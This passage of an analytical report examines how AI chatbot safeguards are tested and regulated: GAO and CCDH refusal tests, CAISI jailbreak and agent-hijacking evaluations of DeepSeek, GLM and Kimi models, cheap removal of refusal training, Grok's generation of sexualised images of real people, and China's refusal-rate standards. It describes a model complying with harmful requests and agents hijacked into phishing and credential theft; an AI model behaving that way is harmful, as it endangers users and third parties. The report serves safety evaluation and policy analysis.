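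The ranking, however, measured whether chatbots would detect signs of the user's intentions and decline to help. CNN and CCDH deliberately included such signs in their prompts, for example racist remarks and terms used by misogynist groups online, and counted a refusal in the chatbot's favour. All four platforms also reacted against the user in GAO's tests, so Claude presumably did there what had earned it a good score in March. But GAO's investigators treated this reaction as an obstacle and kept going until they had a plan. Anthropic suggests in its letter that they did so partly by hiding their purpose, which would have removed the kind of signs that CNN and CCDH had included.

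A high refusal rate gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. A chatbot that refuses nine in ten well-disguised requests would score 90% in a test that grades each response separately, but a user who tries 20 disguises will probably get an answer. GAO would then count that chatbot as a failure, and both results would be correct. Companies also update their models often, so the two teams may not have tested the same version of Claude.

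The March test is probably the better guide to what happens when an angry teenager makes no effort to hide a plan, while GAO's is more relevant to an organised attacker who expects to be refused. Real attackers include both, so a developer needs to do well in both tests. Noticing the danger isn't always enough. According to CCDH's summary, OpenAI staff had flagged the account of the suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The company banned the account but didn't alert the police, and the shooting took place months later.

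### The reaction in Congress

GAO's report has concluding observations but no recommendations section, perhaps because GAO usually directs its recommendations to federal agencies and these products were private. GAO concluded that the technology "can potentially be dangerous" in its current state and that misuse is a growing risk to national and economic security.

Hassan went further, saying that the threat to public safety "is no longer theoretical". She will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks, Mascaro reports. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, and that Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried without success to build missiles with its model's help. These cases partly support Hassan's claim, since they show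 that people do try to use chatbots this way, but they don't establish that any of the shootings depended on AI.

Some members of Congress had taken up the subject before GAO's report appeared. According to MeriTalk, the House passed a bill by Representative August Pfluger that would require the Department of Homeland Security to conduct an annual assessment of the threat from terrorist groups using generative AI. The Senate hadn't voted on it when MeriTalk's article appeared. As the article describes it, the bill wouldn't set a standard for chatbots' safeguards. Pfluger also asked GAO for a separate review.

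## US objections to Chinese and other open-weight models

All four companies in GAO's tests said they had improved their chatbots afterwards. A developer can't do that for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and CAISI has been publishing evaluations of them since 2025. In the first evaluation, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek answered 94% of malicious requests after a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. A year later, another Chinese company had released an open-weight model that could build cyberattacks about as well as a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release.

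### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, most of which measured ability rather than safety.

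In CAISI's jailbreak test, the user is the attacker. CAISI made overtly malicious requests using a well-known jailbreaking technique, and R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of them.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker targets a user by planting instructions in the emails or documents that the user's AI agent reads. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details. NIST's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, so a buyer can't tell from the ratio how often hijacking happens.

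A company that installs an easily hijacked model puts its own data at risk, while an easily jailbroken model mostly endangers other people, whether or not that company uses it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may also do little to prevent hijacking, because an instruction to forward a file looks harmless unless the agent checks who wrote it.

### Chinese models in 2026

CAISI's next evaluations mainly measured capability. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier and reported no safeguard tests.

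CAISI examined safeguards again in July 2026, this time in a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a private set of 30 cyber requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI sent each model the requests unaltered, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. Other AI models graded whether each answer complied and how much relevant detail it contained. The comparison models were GPT-5.5, three versions of Claude Opus, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

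GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even with the best jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. It resisted CAISI's automated hijacking attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. These results are much better than DeepSeek's in 2025, although the two evaluations may have used different requests and jailbreaks.

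But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, the benchmark of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, without mentioning a malicious purpose. An attacker who leaves out the purpose can therefore get this help without a jailbreak. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

Thirty requests is a small sample. A model that answered three of them would score 10%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. A test of this size can separate a model that refuses almost everything from one that refuses almost nothing, but it can't rank two models with similar scores.

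Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out the same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. It was less skilled than the best American models. On ExploitBench's 41 flaws, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

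Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was more alarming. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted defenders five months earlier. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main scores from this analysis. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

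Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and had an interest in showing that its caution over Mythos was justified. But other researchers can check the GLM-5.3 result by downloading the model and attacking it themselves.

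### Whether the comparisons were fair

In the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, the American models had more protection than the Chinese ones. CAISI accessed the American models through cloud services with their developers' classifiers switched on, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without any added filters. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI had also tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 from downloaded weights rather than through the company's own service.

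CAISI replies that people who host these models themselves get them in this form. That is a good answer for a business deciding what to download, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers are worse at training their models to refuse, because some of the American advantage may come from the classifiers. CAISI accepts that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results. It could have separated the effect of training from that of the classifiers by also testing the American models with their classifiers off, as it did when measuring ability. The 2025 comparison did include an American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but NIST's summary gives a single figure for all the American models.

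An earlier test by Cisco suggests that the problem wasn't limited to Chinese models. SecurityWeek reports that Cisco's automated jailbreak succeeded with all 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek R1, compared with 26% on OpenAI's o1. Its success rate on the other models ranged from 36% to 96%.

CAISI may also not have used an up-to-date jailbreak in 2025, since NIST describes the technique only as common. American companies have strong reason to block a widely known attack, so their 8% may show how well they keep up with public jailbreaks rather than how they would cope with a new one. UK AISI's experts, who develop their own attacks, have repeatedly broken American systems. Still, known techniques are a fair test of protection against ordinary criminals, who are likely to try those first. *Security Stress Test*, a study from FAR.AI, found that a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2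 also worked, unchanged, on DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's later method is fairer because it chooses the best of 30 jailbreaks for each model, so a developer is less likely to do well only because it blocked the one the tester picked.

CAISI also had political reasons to find fault with Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate them. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the 2025 results as proof that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood hoped the results would win votes for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

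The later evaluations make it harder to dismiss the figures as propaganda. CAISI published GLM-5.2's good results on jailbreaks and hijacking. In 2025 it said DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. It also says it committed in advance to the ability benchmarks for that evaluation. The Kimi K3 results also carry the name of Britain's institute.

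Chinese testers have found problems too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It placed only four in its two lowest risk categories, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government seems to have answered CAISI's figures in public. Some Chinese commentators reject the whole line of argument. The editors of a Chinese magazine wrote, in their introduction to a translated American report on the dangers of Chinese AI, that such security threats ultimately serve to lobby for the suppression of China (reposted as Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”*, 2026). That may describe some motives in Washington, but it doesn't address whether the models answer dangerous requests.

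In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for more open-source AI and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the Chinese government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

### Why downloadable weights change the question

When Commerce objected to Fable 5, Anthropic switched the model off the same night and added a classifier before bringing it back. Z.ai could withdraw GLM-5.3 from its own service, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee add in a joint report on Chinese models that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Users of those products might therefore not know that they need a repaired version.

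Most safeguards don't come with a downloaded open-weight model. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the model. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring, and Z.ai can't cut off their access by suspending an account.

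Users can also remove the refusal training, either by training the model further on examples in which it complies or by abliteration, which alters the internal computations that lead it to refuse. CAISI used only prompts and tested only models that still had their refusal training, so it calls its jailbreak results a "lower bound" on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model.

Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is cheap. The House chairmen write that someone could strip them from GLM-5.3 for "a few thousand dollars in compute", and Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200. By comparison, FAR.AI estimated the cost of a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 at $14,000 or more. Removal also has to be paid for only once, because whoever does it can share the altered model with everyone else.

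Running the altered model is harder. CAISI used data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2, and few people own such hardware. A criminal group could rent it, but the cloud company might notice what the group was doing. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

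Developers can try to make removing a model's safeguards less useful by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as AISI did with protein models. A user who strips out the refusals then gets a model with less dangerous knowledge, unless further training restores it. This approach may work less well for cyberattacks, because much of the skill they require is ordinary programming. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai set out to build a better coding agent and also got a model that was very good at finding exploits. Removing examples of attacks from the training data might not have prevented that.

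A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 because of the cyber risk. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay. The delay gave defenders some time, but Z.ai could do this only once per model.

### What Washington has proposed

The Biden administration reviewed open weights in 2024. That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce agency, concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting them. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. The agency assessed how much risk open weights added beyond closed models and existing technology, which is the same idea as uplift. Its conclusion was reasonable then, but it depended on what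 open models could do at the time.

By November 2026, the chairmen of the two House committees thought the risks had grown. Their investigation covered three American companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen compared the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

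*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises some of the chairmen's 12 recommendations. They include building American open-weight models, evaluating Chinese ones systematically, and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Companies would also have to know more about which models their software contains.

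These measures address the danger of hijacking better than that of jailbreaking. If an electricity company's AI agent is easy to hijack, banning the model from that company removes the danger there. But banning federal contractors from using a model doesn't stop a criminal from downloading it and using it to attack them. The chairmen cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Restricting which models the banks could use would not have stopped that attacker. Z.ai is already on Commerce's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to the company but doesn't prevent them from downloading its models.

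Business also resisted the recommendations. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that companies across the economy benefit from the models' lower cost (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Another approach is to judge an open-weight model by what it can do without its safeguards. CNAS (2026) argues for assessing Chinese systems' absolute capabilities as well as how far they trail American ones. It recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release. If a determined attacker can remove a model's refusals for a few thousand dollars, its refusal rate is a poor measure of what that attacker could do with it. The same reasoning applies to American open-weight models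 such as gpt-oss.

This approach would have given different answers for the two Chinese models that followed GLM-5.2. Both had weak safeguards, but Kimi K3 couldn't run its own code on any of the ExploitBench targets, while GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks. A regulator looking only at refusals might have treated them alike. The method requires testers to remove the model's refusals, at least in subjects where it often refuses, because they could otherwise mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Seventy-two hours is probably too short for this unless the developer provides the model early.

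A model's high ability doesn't show how much harm it will cause either. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in October that the alarm over GLM-5.3 was greater than the evidence justified. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. That counts against the most dramatic predictions, but a month is a short time, and attacks with a privately run model are hard to trace because the developer has no logs to search.

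### Whether strict rules push people towards open models

Strict safeguards on closed models could lead people to switch to models with almost none. This argument is most plausible for security work. Fable 5's new classifier blocks some routine debugging, while GLM-5.2 didn't refuse a single ExploitBench task. A defender who keeps running into the classifier could switch to GLM-5.2, and so could an attacker. If both did, the American developer would lose customers and could no longer see what either was doing.

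There is little evidence of how often refusals drive users to Chinese models. The House chairmen found that American companies were adopting these models for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and their main findings don't mention refusals. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) likewise describes closed American models losing ground to a cheaper alternative. Companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash presumably don't use models to write exploits. Looser safeguards would therefore probably win back some security researchers, but not most of the companies that worry Congress.

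The argument also depends on how good the open models are. A strict safeguard on a closed model can still deny attackers any capability that the models they can download lack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was far better than any open-weight model at building exploits, so restricting it kept that advantage from attackers. By September, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up, and the restriction achieved much less. In the meantime, Fasano and colleagues say, vetted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This head start was useful if the software's owners fixed the flaws before attackers could find them with GLM-5.3.

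## Grok's image tool and regulators' checks on a promised fix

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, which Z.ai cannot do with GLM-5.3. Elon Musk's social network X said in January 2026 that it had made such a change to its chatbot, Grok, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Two weeks later, Reuters reporters asked Grok for sexualised images of real adults 43 times and got them 29 times. By then Malaysia had lifted its block on Grok because X had confirmed that the new safeguards were in place.

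### What X changed

In summer 2025, Grok's developer, xAI, introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026). By the end of the year, X users were giving Grok photos of real people to alter, and Grok was posting the results publicly. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, citing the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) adds that Grok made at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

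X restricted the tool in two steps. On 9 January it limited image generation to paying users, Fortune (2026) reported. Fewer people could then make the images, but subscribers still could. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop users editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* quotes X as saying the measures apply to all users, "including paid subscribers".

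The announcement was less clear about which versions of Grok it covered. People can use Grok through its public account on X, in a private chat or on its own website. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, the changes included a block on sexualised images in public posts on X and further limits in places "where such content is illegal", though X did not name those places. X could therefore keep its promise about public posts while Grok kept making the same images elsewhere.

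### Tests after the announcement

Reuters ran the most detailed published test, which The Independent describes. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. In the first round, on 14–16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. In the second round, on 27–28 January, Grok produced 29 images from 43 prompts.

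The second round is the fairer test of the fix because the first began on the day of the announcement, when the change may not have reached everyone. By the second, X had had two weeks, and Reuters had asked for comment five days earlier. The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but if nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Reuters couldn't tell whether X had changed anything between the rounds, and the companies didn't answer when it asked.

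Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined, so their developers already had safeguards that stopped these requests.

How well the restrictions worked depended on where people used Grok. Reuters found that the public account on X was no longer posting such images in large numbers, although the chatbot still made them. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, also found that people could avoid the restrictions on X by using Grok's website or Grok Imagine, its image and video tool. It analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January, and Desmarais reports that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence than the Reuters counts because Grok had a mode for adult content, so many of the images may have shown invented people, and because it doesn't measure how many requests Grok refused.

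Two smaller checks gave conflicting results. Euronews, which published Desmarais's article, asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January. Grok declined and said xAI had blocked such content. One refusal is poor evidence that a filter works, and a chatbot can be wrong about its own restrictions. MediaNama, an Indian technology publication, found that Grok's account on X was still altering photos in the way X had promised to prevent, and that the limits varied between paid accounts. That finding comes from a brief summary, Particle News' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, which doesn't give the number of attempts.

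### A missing safeguard or a bypassed one

The Reuters results show a safeguard that was missing or very weak, rather than one that was bypassed. A user bypasses a safeguard when a plain request fails and a disguised one works. The reporters didn't disguise anything, and often volunteered facts that should have led to a refusal. Testers can tell the difference by making the request openly first, and calling a later success a bypass only if the open request fails.

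A safeguard can also work in one product and be missing from another. Desmarais writes that users could "bypass restrictions" by going to Grok's website, but they didn't have to defeat a safeguard, because the restrictions didn't apply to that version of the tool.

Grok had some protection, since 24 of the 98 prompts in the two rounds failed. Only seven brought a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases, Grok returned an error, didn't respond or made a picture of someone else, and Reuters couldn't always establish why. A filter that stops a third of requests gives little protection, because more than 95% of users would get an image within three independent tries.

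This distinction affects both who is responsible and how to fix the problem. A developer can reasonably point to the attacker's effort when a skilled attacker defeats its safeguard, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but not when its product complies with an open request. Anthropic needed a new classifier for an unfamiliar technique after Amazon's report, whereas xAI could have started by applying the restriction on public posts to the rest of Grok.

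X has mostly defended itself by blaming users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's Safety account warned in early January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Those users did wrong, and punishing them may deter others, but X can act only after Grok has made the image and, in this case, often published it. Developers therefore have good reason to accept a duty of their own, as the UK AI Security Institute recommends. A policy against illegal content would also miss some of what Reuters found, because its reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sexual acts, and the resulting images may have been legal in many places.

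xAI called the problem an "isolated" lapse, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with about 200,000 images a day, or with 29 successes in 43 attempts after the announced fix. xAI answered several news organisations' questions with the words "Legacy Media Lies", which doesn't dispute any particular number. X did publish the code of its recommendation algorithm in January, but that code decides which posts people see. It doesn't help outsiders check what Grok will draw.

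### How images differ from weapons and hacking

Recognising that Grok has sexualised a photo takes no expertise, whereas GAO needed experts and site visits to judge whether a chatbot's attack plan would work. The image can also harm the person in it even if another program could have made the same one, so uplift, which was central to the argument over Fable 5, matters much less here. It still helps predict what a fix will achieve, since some users will move to another tool.

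A safeguard's failure rate matters more for images than for weapons. One complete answer about a nerve agent could be catastrophic in the wrong hands, so testers look for any technique that works. The harm from images grows with the number of people affected. If a fix stopped 99% of 200,000 images a day, 2,000 would still get through, which is a serious failure but a large improvement. Researchers can partly measure that improvement by counting public posts before and after a change. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* mentions an earlier AI Forensics study of 50,000 posts about Grok, which could serve as a baseline. But these counts leave out private chats, where Reuters found that the problem continued.

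The picture also doesn't show whether the person in it is real or consented to it. Reuters solved this by having its reporters use their own photos. In Britain, possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime even if the image is artificial (Ofcom, 2026), so journalists can't lawfully test whether Grok refuses to make one. Tests with adults give only indirect evidence about this most serious harm, so regulators need the company's own records.

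### What governments accepted as proof

| Authority | Action | What it relied on | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok, 11–23 January | A meeting with X, and X's confirmation that safeguards were in place | Restored access, with monitoring |
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok for about three weeks | A written commitment from X | Restored access on conditions |
| Ofcom (Britain) | Opened an investigation on 12 January | Information X must supply by law, and Ofcom's own research | Still investigating X's duties on illegal content |
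| European Commission | Opened an investigation on 26 January | Still gathering and assessing evidence | No decision by 3 December |

Indonesia and Malaysia, which both have strict laws against online pornography, were the first two countries to block Grok. Malaysia's communications regulator met representatives of X on 21 January and restored access two days later. According to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026), the regulator cited X's explanations and "initial confirmation" and said it would keep monitoring. The report doesn't mention any test by the regulator before it lifted the block. The Philippines also lifted a block after X's announcement. The Daily Tribune had asked in *Malaysia lifts Grok ban* (2026) whether the Philippine government would verify that X had put the promised safeguards in place.

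Indonesia asked for a written commitment, and X submitted a document with what the communications ministry called concrete steps to improve the service and prevent abuse, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Indonesia lets Grok back online under tight supervision* reports that X told the ministry it had already restricted some features. The ministry treated the commitment as a starting point and warned that it would block Grok again after further violations, according to Digital Watch's *Grok returns to Indonesia as X agrees to tightened oversight*. A written promise gives officials something specific to enforce, but it is no better than a spoken one as evidence that a filter works.

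The Reuters reporters were in the United States and Britain, and X said it had added restrictions in some other places, so the Reuters results don't prove that Malaysia or Indonesia made a mistake. A few dozen prompts from a local account would have shown whether those restrictions worked in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. Both governments had the most leverage while their blocks were in force, so that was the best time to run such a test.

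Ofcom took longer and demanded more. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal case under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. When X announced its restrictions, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong. The following week it sent X legally binding requests for information. A company can be fined for answering these late or inaccurately, so its answers are more credible than a voluntary assurance. The answers can also cover things that testing the tool with prompts can't reveal, such as whether X assessed the risks before releasing it.

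Ofcom also ran its own tests of X, and of Grok within X, in February and March 2026, using accounts and devices it managed. Its *Transparency notice* (2023), a page it updates when it plans new research, describes the tests, but Ofcom has not published the results. It announced the tests on 17 February, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), so X knew about them, unlike the companies in GAO's covert tests. For a later set of checks on several platforms, Ofcom planned to use, where necessary, accounts that nobody could trace to it.

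The Online Safety Act limited what Ofcom could check because it mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through search. It usually does not cover images that a chatbot makes in a private conversation without searching the internet. Pornographic images are an exception, but the main requirement for them is an age check. Ofcom therefore said in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. Its case covered X, where public posting had improved, but not the separate website, where AI Forensics had found that people could avoid the restrictions.

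Other British rules cover some of this gap. Since 6 February it has been illegal to create or request such intimate images of an adult without consent, even if nobody shares them. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into both X and xAI. It is examining whether they built adequate safeguards into Grok against harmful images made from people's personal data.

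By October, Ofcom had found one fault, which in some circumstances let accounts see pornography on X without proving their age. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says that X fixed this immediately and that the fault was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, without deciding whether X had broken the law, and continued investigating illegal content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom had disclosed new restrictions on Grok, but Ofcom's case page describes only the change to age checks.

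In May, Ofcom accepted more measurable commitments from X on hate and terrorist content, with targets for reviewing users' reports faster. The News International reports that X's first quarterly figures met those targets, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how X handled the content. A similar arrangement for Grok could require X to publish how often each version refuses a standard set of requests, and let a regulator repeat the test. X could still do well on that set and fail on other requests, so the regulator would have to keep changing the test.

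In the United States, California's attorney general ordered X and xAI on 16 January to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent. Another 35 state attorneys general wrote to ask how xAI would prevent such images. California's office told Reuters that its investigation was still under way, but wouldn't comment further.

The European Commission's case comes under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before adding Grok's features, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). X could have broken the Act even if its later fix worked perfectly. The Commission could fine X or accept a binding commitment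 from it. dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026) reports that in July the Commission approved X's planned changes in an older case, over matters such as advertising transparency, after fining X €120 million.

The Grok case was still open when an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in early December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules of this kind or should enforce the ones it has. Enforcement of the existing rules has been slow. More than ten months after opening their investigations, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had said publicly whether X's January fix worked.

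## Written rules in China and the European Union

China's rules specify how often a chatbot must refuse harmful requests, unlike the laws that Ofcom and the European Commission are applying to Grok. Under these rules, a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on a permitted list. For the most capable models, a code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but gives no number.

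### China's three question banks

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, issued in July 2023, require a security assessment of services that could influence public opinion. In February 2024 the Chinese standards committee TC260 published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which explains how to carry out the assessment. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes this document as the standard for the assessment. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China issued the current national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in April 2025. This standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect that November and keeps the pass rates from the 2024 document.

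Each provider writes three banks of test questions, draws a random sample from each and puts the questions to its model:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

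The third test is a strength of the Chinese approach because it keeps a provider from passing the other two with a model that refuses everything. When the US government settled its dispute with Anthropic over Fable 5, neither side published a limit on how many harmless requests the new classifier could block.

The first test applies to the model's output before other software processes it, so a provider can't pass by putting a keyword filter in front of a badly trained model. But the result covers only one layer of protection, and the product customers use may be safer than the score suggests.

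The numbers have become less binding since 2024. TC260 put all three pass rates in its main text as requirements, but the 2025 standard has only the 90% rate in its main text. The 95% and 5% rates, the sample sizes and the sizes of the banks are in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text still requires the model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but gives no rate for either. The whole standard is also formally classed as recommended, according to a vendor's catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025*.

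### What a pass says about reworded questions

Suppose a provider samples 300 forbidden questions and its model refuses 285, or exactly 95%. A user asks one of those 285, is refused, and starts rewording it.

The test score doesn't show how many attempts a user will need to get an answer, because two models that both score 95% can differ widely. If a model recognises the topic in any wording, and each new attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the user needs 14 attempts for an even chance. But the provider may have trained the model on the question bank, and the model may have learned little more than those particular wordings. If it refuses only half of the unfamiliar ones, a user who makes five attempts will succeed 97% of the time.

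The 2025 standard makes this kind of overfitting more likely. It suggests that providers build a bank of questions that produce risky answers, use it to improve the model, and test the model again, but it doesn't tell them to keep those questions out of the final test. Providers are supposed to update their banks at least once a month, which helps, but the standard doesn't specify how many questions they must replace.

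Another rule could stop a persistent user. In 2024 TC260 told providers to take measures such as suspending service when someone entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day. A user limited to five attempts at the first model would have a 23% chance of success. The 2025 standard lets providers choose the limit themselves. Under both versions, the limit works only if the provider recognises the reworded requests as harmful, which the rewording is meant to prevent.

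A model can also pass on its average score while failing completely on one subject. The bank of forbidden questions must cover 17 risks, with at least 20 questions on each. If a bank of 500 had 20 questions on terrorism and extremism, a random sample of 300 would include about 12 of them, and the model can give 15 wrong answers and still pass. A model that answered every terrorism and extremism question and refused all the others would pass about 95% of the time.

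Neither document limits how many samples a provider may draw. A model that refuses 94% of the questions in a 500-question bank should fail, but about one sample in six would show a refusal rate of 95% or above. A provider could keep drawing samples until the model passed.

The 2025 standard requires providers to continuously monitor what users enter, to prevent injection, adversarial and other attacks. But the suggested assessment checks only whether the provider has a monitoring system, a method of detecting attacks, and logs. It doesn't require anyone to attack the model and count the successes. A provider could therefore pass this check even if its model is easy to jailbreak.

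DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, and Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, helped draft the 2024 document. CAISI later found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek's service broke the Chinese rules, because CAISI ran downloaded weights rather than DeepSeek's service. The Chinese test also doesn't require disguised questions, so a model could pass it and still do as badly as R1-0528 did in CAISI's test.

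### Political content and enforcement

The first group of risks in the Chinese standard is content that violates "socialist core values". It includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, violence and pornography. The second group covers discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or health. These two groups contain the 17 risks that the bank of forbidden questions must cover. The standard's other 14 risks concern matters such as copyright, privacy and unreliable medical information.

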